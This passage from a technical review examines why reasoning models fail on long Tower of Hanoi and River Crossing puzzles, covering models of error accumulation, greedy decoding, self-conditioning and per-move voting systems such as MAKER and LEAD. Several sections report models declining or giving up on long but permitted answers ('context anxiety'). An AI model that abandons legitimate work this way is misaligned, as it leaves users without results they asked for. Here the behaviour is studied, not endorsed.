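| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 60% | 29% | 5% | 0% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 88% | 66% | 34% | 7% | 0% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 83% | 61% | 22% | 4% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 82% | 55% | 16% | 2% | 10.7% |
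| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 52% | 22% | 3% | 0% | 5.1% |

Apple ran most of its experiments on the two models with the highest shares in the last column. This supports Lawsen's revised objection, because much of what Apple recorded as reasoning failure may have been models declining to write a long answer.

The percentages combine all tower sizes, however, and most failures occurred on the largest towers. About two thirds of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures were at ten and twelve disks, and Igbinedion and colleagues say that this model and DeepSeek-R1 refused nearly all of the hardest problems. If Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up in all its failures at ten and twelve disks, those cases would account for 67 of the 73 percentage points. Only about a fifth of its failures on eight disks or fewer would then be cases of giving up, and the rest would be attempts that went wrong.

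Gemini 2.5 Flash is a more direct counterexample. Its responses rarely included complaints about length, yet it had the lowest accuracy at every size from five disks up, falling from 80% at six disks to 22% at eight. Reluctance to write out the answer therefore explains very little of this model's collapse. The same holds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed 45% of the eight-disk problems, although only about a tenth of its failures were attributed to context anxiety.

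The table also shows that accuracy fell steeply between six and ten disks even without Apple's instruction to include complete lists. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 kept some accuracy at ten disks, where Apple had reported complete collapse, so the instruction may have lowered it somewhat. But the two studies also differ in answer format and peg names, so the gap cannot be attributed to the instruction alone.

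To estimate the effect of context anxiety, the researchers compared runs flagged for it with unflagged runs, adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Flagged runs were 15.3 percentage points less accurate, and their correct answers were about 2,300 tokens longer. These are correlations, and the causation could run either way, because a model that is already struggling may be more likely to write that the task is too long.

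The researchers think models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. After each run, they showed the model its solution and asked it to estimate how many tokens the solution had taken. The estimates were about 24% too high in flagged runs and 19% too low in the others. These estimates are weak evidence about why the model stopped, because they were collected only afterward.

The researchers then tried to reduce the behaviour by training GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published, on reasoning traces that had led to correct solutions and contained no complaints about length. The traces came from towers with even numbers of disks, and the researchers tested the model on odd numbers. At seven disks, the rate of detected complaints fell from 63% to 34%, and the number of correct solutions rose from one to two out of 30. At five disks, the number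 of correct solutions rose from 23 to 25.

If the model had failed mainly because it was unwilling to write, roughly halving the complaints should have helped much more. Instead, the trained model wrote longer traces and still got the wrong answer. Seven disks may be too many for a model of this size, and a larger one might gain more from the same training.

Some of the study's numbers warrant caution. Three people who labelled 50 traces agreed only moderately, and the automatic judges missed about a fifth of the traces that people had flagged. The judges flagged complaints about length without checking whether the model had actually cut its answer short. Some reported accuracies, such as 2%, are impossible when each of 30 problems counts as solved or unsolved, so small differences in the table mean little.

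The twelve-disk results are the least reliable. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that the Claude models use about 25 tokens per move in their format. At that rate, the 4,095 moves would need about 102,000 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit, although the paper says every problem fitted. A Claude model that called the twelve-disk answer too long would therefore have been right. At ten disks, the same estimate gives about 25,600 tokens, so the complaint would have been wrong unless the trace was very long.

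### Asking for a few moves at a time

Another way to test the token-limit objection is to keep every answer short, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using Apple's prompts with small changes. They gave the model the current position and asked only for the next few moves, then repeated the request from the resulting position until the model solved the puzzle or failed. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks.

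The model still began to fail at around eight disks. No single answer came close to the token limit, so the length of the complete list of moves cannot have been the direct cause. Each request was also, in effect, an interrupted puzzle, which goal recursion can continue using only the current position.

The trace lengths followed a similar pattern to Apple's. The average number of tokens per request rose with the number of disks and then dropped at the sizes where the model failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues prefer this average to the total for the whole puzzle because a run that fails on an early request uses few tokens in total, even if it uses many per request. Each request asked for only a few moves, so avoiding a long answer doesn't easily explain the drop. But the model still had access to the number of disks and may have responded to the size of the whole task.

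In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns. Each copy had to work out the current position from the moves in a shared memory before proposing the next few. The results were worse, and the copies began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Four disks need only 15 moves, so the length of the answer did not cause the failure. The copies apparently lost track of where their moves were meant to lead.

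The replication tested one model, with ten trials per size, so it can't locate the point of collapse precisely. It concludes that output limits partly explain Apple's results, but that the models also had real difficulty at about eight disks. That fits the token arithmetic, which explains failures on the largest towers but not on mid-sized ones.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's criticism of River Crossing was correct. Apple had tested puzzles with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a three-seat boat, which have no solution. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a two-seat boat can carry at most three pairs across, a three-seat boat can carry at most five, and a boat with four or more seats can carry any number.

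Six pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat, so failing that puzzle did not show any weakness in a model, and a model that recognised it as impossible would also have scored zero. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues restrict the experiment to fewer than six pairs. They say the puzzle changes considerably starting at six pairs, where the best boat size is four, but they don't call the removed cases unsolvable.

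They also point out that the models had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings. This is a fair defence, and in some ways the result supports the argument from size better than the Tower of Hanoi results do, because the token limit can't explain failure on an 11-line answer. But it is evidence only about the models Apple tested. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, it had little trouble with two-seat boats.

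It also solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which took up to 200 crossings. These puzzles need little planning because a simple routine solves them. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far bank. With 100 pairs, this takes 98 round trips and a final crossing for the last two pairs, or 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the solver never has to check whether an arrangement is safe.

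Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most tokens and had its lowest success rates on much smaller puzzles, those with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. The boat fits only one complete pair and one other person, and somebody has to row back. No routine as simple as the shuttle works, so the solver must keep splitting pairs and checking who is left with whom.

A puzzle's size is an unreliable measure of how much planning it needs. In the river-crossing puzzle, a model can succeed with 100 pairs by repeating one step, yet fail with five pairs when it has to choose its crossings carefully. Similarly, the ten-disk tower is larger than the three-disk swap but needs less planning.

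### Results from later models

Apple's experiments used models available in early 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported tests of six models on nine puzzles, each divided into levels of difficulty. The models were Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

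All six models solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, and the weaker ones began to fail at level 3. At level 4, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded, while the others "collapsed". Utsho and colleagues define a collapse as a run in which the model gives no complete, readable answer within its budget, and they count a complete but wrong answer as a failure instead. The level 4 collapses could therefore include models that ran out of tokens or declined to continue. The researchers set budgets high enough for the easier levels and did not raise them for the harder ones. They may also use "collapse" more loosely in places, since they report almost no collapses for GPT-5 Pro across the whole study.

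The paper tries to infer a model's method from the shape of its decline in accuracy. It hypothesizes that accuracy should fall gradually if the model follows a real algorithm and abruptly if it relies on pattern matching. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of this because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a solver that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate per move will show a steep fall. The paper's own formula for success on the puzzle implies this.

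The ranking of models changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its runs correct, and it stayed accurate on hard logic problems that the other models failed. But it was among the models whose accuracy collapsed at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek V3.2 did better there but failed early on several other puzzles. If solving larger towers reflected a general ability to plan, the models that solved the largest towers should also have done well on the other planning puzzles.

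Igbinedion and colleagues made the only direct comparison between an older and a newer version of the same model. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, and accuracy rose from 41% to 55% at eight disks and from 8% to 16% at ten. A model that had gained a general method might be expected to improve much more sharply. The modest gains look more like the same method with fewer mistakes, although better recall of long solutions could also produce them. None of these scores can be assumed to hold for models released since the tests.

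## How small errors accumulate over a long solution

If a language model knows a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi but occasionally makes a mistake while writing out the moves, a collapse in its accuracy reflects how reliably it executes the method and is poor evidence that it doesn't know one.

### A constant chance of error

Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability p, regardless of the moves before it, and one mistake ruins the whole solution. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, so the probability of getting them all right is

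accuracy = p^(2^N − 1).

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

An error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent on most tests of language models. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that such a rate makes failure inevitable on a task that needs thousands of correct steps in a row.

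Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle correctly is roughly squared. A solver that succeeds 90% of the time at one size will succeed about 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% of the time at the next five sizes, even if its method doesn't change.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a solver can complete a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 moves at p = 0.99, 693 at p = 0.999 and 6,931 at p = 0.9999, enough for six, nine and twelve disks respectively. Cutting the error rate to a tenth adds only about three disks, so a model can become much more reliable and its accuracy can still collapse at nearly the same puzzle size.

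The accuracies that Igbinedion and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 3.7 give a rough check on the formula. Under the formula, they imply an error rate per move of 0.13% at six disks, 0.24% at seven, 0.35% at eight and 0.25% at ten. These rates are of the same order of magnitude, so the formula accounts for much of the collapse, although the rate nearly triples between six and eight disks. The estimates are rough, partly because some of the failures were refusals to write out the answer.

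The formula is also too strict because it doesn't allow for recovery. In Apple's tests, a model could make a legal but wrong move, undo it and still succeed.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in a few runs instead, more of the other runs are flawless, so the success rate is higher than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. For example, a model that gets 10% of its moves wrong in one run out of ten and makes no errors in the rest has an average error rate of 1%, yet it solves about 90% of eight-disk puzzles. With the same average rate and independent errors, it would solve 8%. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula with a 5% error rate and argues that it gives an upper bound on success, because one error can make the next more likely. But those further errors don't lower the success rate,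 because a solution that contains one error has already failed.

### A formula for errors that build up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, propose a formula in which errors are not independent. It covers long, repetitive tasks with a single correct output, such as arithmetic, reversing a list or listing Tower of Hanoi moves. They derive it in four steps:

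1. Imagine a network that does the task perfectly. The real language model behaves like a copy of that network whose parameters are slightly off.
2. Before writing each token, the network computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and picks the token whose own vector is closest. A small discrepancy between the real vector and the ideal one does no harm, because the right token is still the closest. The model writes a wrong token only when the length of the discrepancy exceeds some threshold τ.
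3. The whole answer is therefore correct only if the largest discrepancy during the run stays below τ.
4. That largest discrepancy has q independent components, which correspond to directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²c², where c is the length of the task and σ sets the level of noise.

The factor c² comes from attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each step of these tasks depends on only a few earlier tokens, but Raju and Netrapalli argue that the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Longer tasks have more irrelevant tokens. If the effects of these tokens were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the variance of the discrepancy would grow in proportion to c. If they all push the same way, the discrepancy grows in proportion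 to c, and its variance in proportion to c².

The accuracy is the probability that the squares of the q components add up to less than τ²:

a(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), with r = qσ²/τ².

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from t = 0 to t = y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity.

The parameter r measures noise. When c equals 1/√r, the average squared discrepancy reaches the square of the threshold, so accuracy falls steeply around that length, which is about 100 moves if r = 0.0001. Raju and Netrapalli interpret q as the number of plausible wrong tokens. They expect it to be small because most of the vocabulary is rarely plausible when a model is listing moves.

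They report that a formula that assumes independent errors fits their data poorly. They attribute this to the model using the same attention parameters throughout, so that if it represents an early token wrongly, the mistake affects every later step that uses the token. The table shows how the two formulas differ when both give 50% accuracy at the same length, with q = 3 in the second.

| Length of task | Constant, independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
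|---|---|---|
| A quarter of that length | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 71% | 98% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 10% |
| Four times | 6% | 1% |

If errors are independent, accuracy falls from the first few moves. In the other formula, discrepancies too small to change a token cause no mistakes, so accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly.

### Testing the formula on the Tower of Hanoi

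Raju and Netrapalli asked three reasoning models for the first c moves of a ten-disk solution and varied c. The prompt included a rule for using the binary form of the move number to find which disk to move, and the circuit each disk follows. To rule out memorised solutions, they also shuffled the disks' labels, so that the smallest might be 0, the next 7 and the next 8. By default, they ran 200 trials for each value of c and marked a list wrong if it contained any mistake.

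Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curves followed the formula. The fitted values imply that accuracy falls to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The value of q was close to 3 for all three models.

The prompt gave the models an explicit rule, which left them nothing to plan, and the number of disks never changed. The experiment therefore shows that a reasoning model's accuracy can collapse over a long list of moves even when no planning is required. A steep fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a method.

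The formula's close fit to accuracy is weaker evidence about what goes wrong inside the model. The formula has two parameters, which the researchers fitted separately for each model and task, and a close fit doesn't establish that attention caused the errors. They also tried a version in which the variance grows in proportion to c instead of c², and it fitted equally well on average across all models and tasks. They preferred c² because it gave smaller values of q that were easier to interpret. The derivation depends on whether the stray effects of attention reinforce one another or partly cancel, and these results can't settle that question.

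The interpretation of q is also uncertain. On a task of repeated multiplication and addition, the fitted value was about 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may differ that much in how many wrong tokens they consider, or q may reflect other differences between them.

Raju and Netrapalli tried to reduce errors in multiplication by helping the model attend to the right tokens. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the numbers as polynomials, which tags each digit with its place. Flash did better with this prompt than either it or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. This is what one would expect if misdirected attention caused the mistakes. But the new prompt also prescribed a different way of multiplying and told the model to check its conversions carefully, and either change could have helped.

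Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out every use of memory. The disks still move between the pegs in the standard order, so a model that remembered that order could fill in the new labels. Some evidence suggests that the familiar puzzle is easier. If the fitted curve for DeepSeek-R1 held for longer lists, the model would get about 0.2% of 255-move lists right, but in Apple's experiments it solved 18.2% of standard eight-disk puzzles, which need at least 255 moves. Recall, or more practice with the usual way of writing the solution, might explain the difference. The binary rule could also be harder for the model to apply than the method it would otherwise use.

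### An addition task where the formula failed

The formula did not work for every task. When Raju and Netrapalli asked the models to add two numbers of equal length, it fit the results of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were too erratic to fit. The researchers suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths. That would violate the first step of the derivation, which assumes one procedure with slightly wrong parameters.

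The researchers tested their explanation with a new prompt that told the models to split each number into digits, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair and carry, and write down the result of every step. The prompt did not use the word "addition", so as not to trigger methods the models had already learned. All three models now followed the formula, which supports the explanation.

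A model that isn't given a rule for the Tower of Hanoi might also change methods as the puzzle gets larger. A curve fitted to results from a model following a prescribed rule can't show whether this happens.

### Where the first error occurs

The position of the first wrong move is a more direct test of error accumulation than the share of puzzles solved. Shojaee and colleagues replayed failed solutions and recorded where each first went wrong. With ten disks, the first error typically came around move 100 of 1,023. With eight disks, it came around move 40 or 50 of 255 (the paper gives both figures). With twelve disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50. The researchers take this as a sign that models apply their strategies inconsistently across puzzle sizes.

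The simulator stopped only at illegal moves, so a model may have made its first mistake earlier, with a legal move that later led to an illegal one.

Srivastava and colleagues describe such a failure in Qwen3-4B, a small model that they gave a seven-disk puzzle with pegs A, B and C. The model's first 22 moves were correct. Move 23 should have moved the smallest disk, but the model tried to move disk 5 from A to C. The shortest solution makes that move at move 16, so disk 5 was already on C. The model went on listing invalid moves and stopped at move 63, stating that all the disks had reached C. Seven disks need 127 moves, while six need 63. Srivastava and colleagues classify this as a failure of state tracking.

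Any solver that executes a procedure imperfectly could make a slip like this. Why the first slip should come earlier when there are more disks is harder to explain. The shortest solutions for ten and twelve disks begin with the same 1,023 moves, so a solver with a constant error rate would be equally likely to complete the first 50 moves correctly in both. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fail earlier with twelve disks, something other than the moves themselves must have changed.

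The difference may be partly chance. With a constant error rate of 1% per move, about 40% of runs fail within the first 50 moves, while 37% get past move 100. A few early failures at twelve disks and a few late ones at ten therefore don't prove that the error rates differ. An average over 25 runs would typically be off by about 20 moves, so an average below 50 at one size and above 100 at the other would suggest a real difference but not prove it.

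Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are a clearer sign that the error rate changes with puzzle size. The model almost always solved the five-disk puzzle. If "almost always" means 95% of the time, its error rate on that puzzle was about 0.17% per move. At the same rate, it would solve 18% of ten-disk puzzles, and when it failed, its first error would come at about move 370 on average. Its first error actually came at around move 100, which suggests a rate several times higher.

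Several things could raise the error rate on larger puzzles. Because Apple's prompt asked for every explored solution in full, a larger puzzle could fill the reasoning trace with more tokens for the model to confuse. This would fit Raju and Netrapalli's account, though they didn't test it because they kept the number of disks fixed. A model might also switch to a less reliable method when there are many disks. Or it might recall separate solutions for different sizes, and solutions for twelve disks might be rarer in its training data. The first-failure data are evidence against an executor with a constant error rate, but they don't support planning or recall over an executor whose reliability depends on puzzle size.

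Reasoning models got further on average before failing than the matching models without reasoning, but their failure points mostly varied more. Shojaee and colleagues take this wider spread as a sign of instability, but a lower constant error rate would also produce it. When each move has the same small chance of error, the standard deviation of the first failure move is about as large as its average, so a solver that gets further on average will also vary more.

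### Removing the randomness from sampling

The random choice of tokens at temperature 1 may cause occasional errors. To test whether this caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding).

Greedy decoding did not help. With it, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks, where it had reached 18.2% accuracy with random sampling. In Blocks World, the model solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles with sampling but collapsed at that size with greedy decoding. The researchers conclude that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse.

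That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not rule out accumulated errors as the explanation. Greedy decoding prevents a mistake only when the right token has the highest score. Suppose that at one difficult move the model gives the right token a probability of 18% and a particular wrong token 82%. If it makes every other move correctly, it will solve 18% of the puzzles with sampling and none with greedy decoding, which picks the wrong token every time.

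Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found mistakes of this kind in Checker Jumping. They gave models the strategy, asked for each move separately and repeated every request many times. The models got most steps right almost every time, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few steps in the larger puzzles. The hard steps differed between models. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini had no such hard steps and failed at most two of 25 attempts at any one move. Systematic errors have therefore been shown in Checker Jumping, but they are only a possible explanation for DeepSeek-R1's greedy failures on the Tower of Hanoi, since the models were different and Apple's had to write the whole solution at once.

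Raju and Netrapalli's account does not depend on sampling either. The discrepancies they derive arise in the vector that the network computes before the software picks a token, and temperature does not affect that vector. If they are right, a model's errors can look random across puzzles but recur whenever it gets exactly the same input.

Repeating the greedy test also adds little evidence, because Apple used a single standard puzzle for each number of disks, and repeated runs on the same prompt at temperature 0 should give nearly identical answers. The result at eight disks is therefore close to a single failed attempt. With sampling, the model failed more than four out of five attempts, so one failure is not surprising. A better test would use many versions of the eight-disk puzzle, for example with different peg names, and run each once at temperature 0.

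### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues studied execution with a task that requires even less planning than the Tower of Hanoi. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. The prompt supplied everything the model needed, including which words to use and in what order.

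In the first experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. The same trends appeared at temperature 0. The models could look up a value or add two numbers almost perfectly when they had to do only one of these. Most of the difficulty came from keeping the running total up to date. A Tower of Hanoi solver has to do something similar if it must remember where the disks are.

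Models became less accurate as the task went on, even when the researchers judged each update separately and ignored earlier mistakes in the total. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 remained almost perfectly accurate, so the length of the text had little effect on them. But the more errors the researchers inserted, the more new errors the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because developers train models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

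Self-conditioning cannot explain the first error in a list of moves, since no earlier error in the list could have triggered it. It could explain why a model such as Qwen3-4B makes dozens of invalid moves after its first error. It could also affect the final answer of a reasoning model whose trace contains several failed attempts.

However, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a text in the most likely way, or earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the software removed their old reasoning traces from the conversation. If the second reason is correct, the result is weak evidence about errors within a single long trace, where the model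 can still see its failed attempts.

Reasoning also let models execute far more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six values without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100. In tests requiring at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 values, Claude Sonnet 4 up to 432, Grok 4 up to 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 120. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540.

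Those rates do not carry over directly to the Tower of Hanoi. A model can add numbers in any order or in groups, but each disk move depends on the position left by earlier ones. In Raju and Netrapalli's fitted curves, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy falls to 80% at about 90 Tower of Hanoi moves, not far from its 120 additions. DeepSeek-R1's falls to 80% at only about 27 moves, although it could add over 100 values. The number of steps a model can execute reliably therefore depends on the task.

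Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's experiments had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before failing. Their running-sum task makes this plausible, since it shows that models can fail at a long task even when told exactly what to do. But a model could also get the early moves right by recalling them, and the running-sum results can't show which method a model used on the Tower of Hanoi.

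## Splitting a long solution into single moves

If occasional slips cause most failures on large towers, models should do better when they produce one move at a time, so that they never have to work through a long text, and when software checks each move before the next. Researchers have tried both changes, and have also tested having software keep track of the disks.

### A million moves without an error

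*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Its language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model, though it wrote a few hundred tokens of working before each answer.

MAKER called the model separately for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and instructions to follow a fixed circuit, in which disk 1 moved clockwise (0 → 1 → 2 → 0) because the number of disks was even. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the software copied both into the next prompt.

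Before the full run, the researchers measured how often several models got single moves wrong. Small models without reasoning did about as well as more advanced reasoning models and cost less. Adding disks hardly changed the error rates, whereas in Apple's experiments the error rate per move seemed to rise with the number of disks. Shorter texts may explain the difference, since Raju and Netrapalli attribute errors to stray attention to irrelevant tokens, and a prompt with a single position contains few of those. But the rule included in MAKER's prompt could also have kept the error rate steady.

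MAKER sampled at least three responses for each move and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 10% of responses longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

One response shows why length is a warning sign. The only legal move that left disk 1 in place was disk 3 from peg 2 to peg 0. The model treated disk 2 as free to move, although it lay under disk 1, and so counted three legal moves. It then went over the same position repeatedly until it hit that round's limit of 2,048 tokens.

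### The mathematics of voting

Suppose each response is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong responses give the same answer. Voting stops when one answer leads by k votes.

If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has j + k votes of its own. Any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. That sequence has probability (1 − p)^(j+k) × p^j. The original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image, so the right answer wins with probability

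1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of completing a solution of s moves without an error is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power s. The table gives the result for 20 disks.

| Lead required (k) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single response) | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | almost 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | almost 0 | 99% | over 99.99% |
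| 8 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At p = 0.99, requiring a lead of one more vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. The system can then handle about 99 times as many moves with the same overall chance of success, or six to seven more disks. Without voting, cutting the error rate to a tenth adds only about three disks.

Meyerson and colleagues estimate the expected cost as roughly

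c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one response and v is the share of responses that pass the length and format checks. When nearly every response is valid and correct, the cost is close to k responses per move. For MAKER, that means at least 3,145,725 responses. The shortest response in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so even if they were all that short, the total would be about 800 million tokens. Writing the list once, at 12 tokens per move, would take about 13 million.

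Asking for more moves per response would save calls, but responses would agree on a correct answer less often, because a single wrong move makes the whole response wrong. By the researchers' formula, at p = 0.99, the full solution would cost about 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per response as with single moves, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000 moves per response.

### When the votes share a mistake

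The calculation assumes the model is equally reliable on every move. But an average error rate of one in a thousand could also come from a few moves that the model usually gets wrong. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote, it wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and 2% of the time when it is ten.

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable solvers, gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If the correlation between any two voters is γ, the share of correct votes among n voters varies as much as it would among n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. By this measure, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The paper also proves that shared errors only slow majority voting down, as long as they leave every voter more than 50% accurate.

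*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models shared errors as a hidden failure that occurs with probability q and changes every voter's error rate. If the failure makes most voters wrong, adding votes can't lower the overall error rate much below q. A 90% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle would require q to be at most about one in ten million per move.

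To check for shared mistakes, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong in both runs. This suggests that shared mistakes are not common, but it is weak evidence against rare ones. If ten moves in the full solution were unusually difficult, a sample of 10,000 would probably miss them all.

The full run had some shared mistakes. If errors were independent, the first two responses should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. With lenient limits on length and format, both were wrong on many more moves, and discarding suspect responses removed some of these cases.

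One move took 18 votes to decide. Peg 1 held only disk 13, while peg 2 held disk 14 at the bottom and disks 11 to 2 above it. The right move was disk 2 onto disk 13. In the wrong responses that the paper prints, the model treated disk 14, the first number in the list for peg 2, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Those responses agreed on the move but gave different positions afterwards, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted them as votes for the same wrong answer.

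### Choosing a move and updating the board

Pushkin and Abbé applied the same approach to Checker Jumping, where some models got a few moves wrong more than half the time. They gave models the strategy for the puzzle and compared three ways of carrying it out. A model could write the whole solution in one response, write as many moves as it chose and then restart from the position reached, or write one move per call. They ran the same comparison on the Tower of Hanoi.

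Making one move per call generally worked best. Because it usually beat restarting, which also clears away old text, the researchers argue that isolating each move matters more than limiting the length of the text. GPT-5.2, however, did better with restarts on larger puzzles.

The models had to return both the move and the new position, so the researchers could separate errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the position. o4-mini mostly chose the wrong move on the Tower of Hanoi, but in Checker Jumping it mostly chose correctly and then updated the board wrongly. When a red checker had to join a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out, and GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with blue ones. Disks are easier to copy because each has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

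Choosing a move and updating the board were tested separately, with 32 votes taken on every step. When o4-mini had to do both, it was about as accurate as when it was told the move and only had to update the board. Its failures in Checker Jumping were therefore mostly errors in copying a row of letters, which are a poor measure of planning.

The strategy for Checker Jumping requires a little planning. The model must try each legal move, write out the resulting board and reject the move if the board contains one of three losing patterns. This is one-move lookahead, although the prompt supplies the test for a bad position. The fixed circuit for the Tower of Hanoi requires no lookahead.

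### Errors that one-move calls cannot undo

When a model works one move at a time, a checker that goes missing from the board stays missing, because the next call receives the faulty board with nothing to compare it against. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. On the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can recover from a wrong but legal move by using goal recursion, which works from any legal position. But Pushkin and Abbé's Tower prompt also used the fixed circuit, which can loop once the disks leave the standard path.

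The proposed solution, LEAD, first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if every response agrees. If the responses disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one. The software discards any continuation that contradicts a move already made, then takes votes on the disputed move until one answer leads by three votes. The table gives the percentage of Checker Jumping puzzles solved.

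| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
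| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
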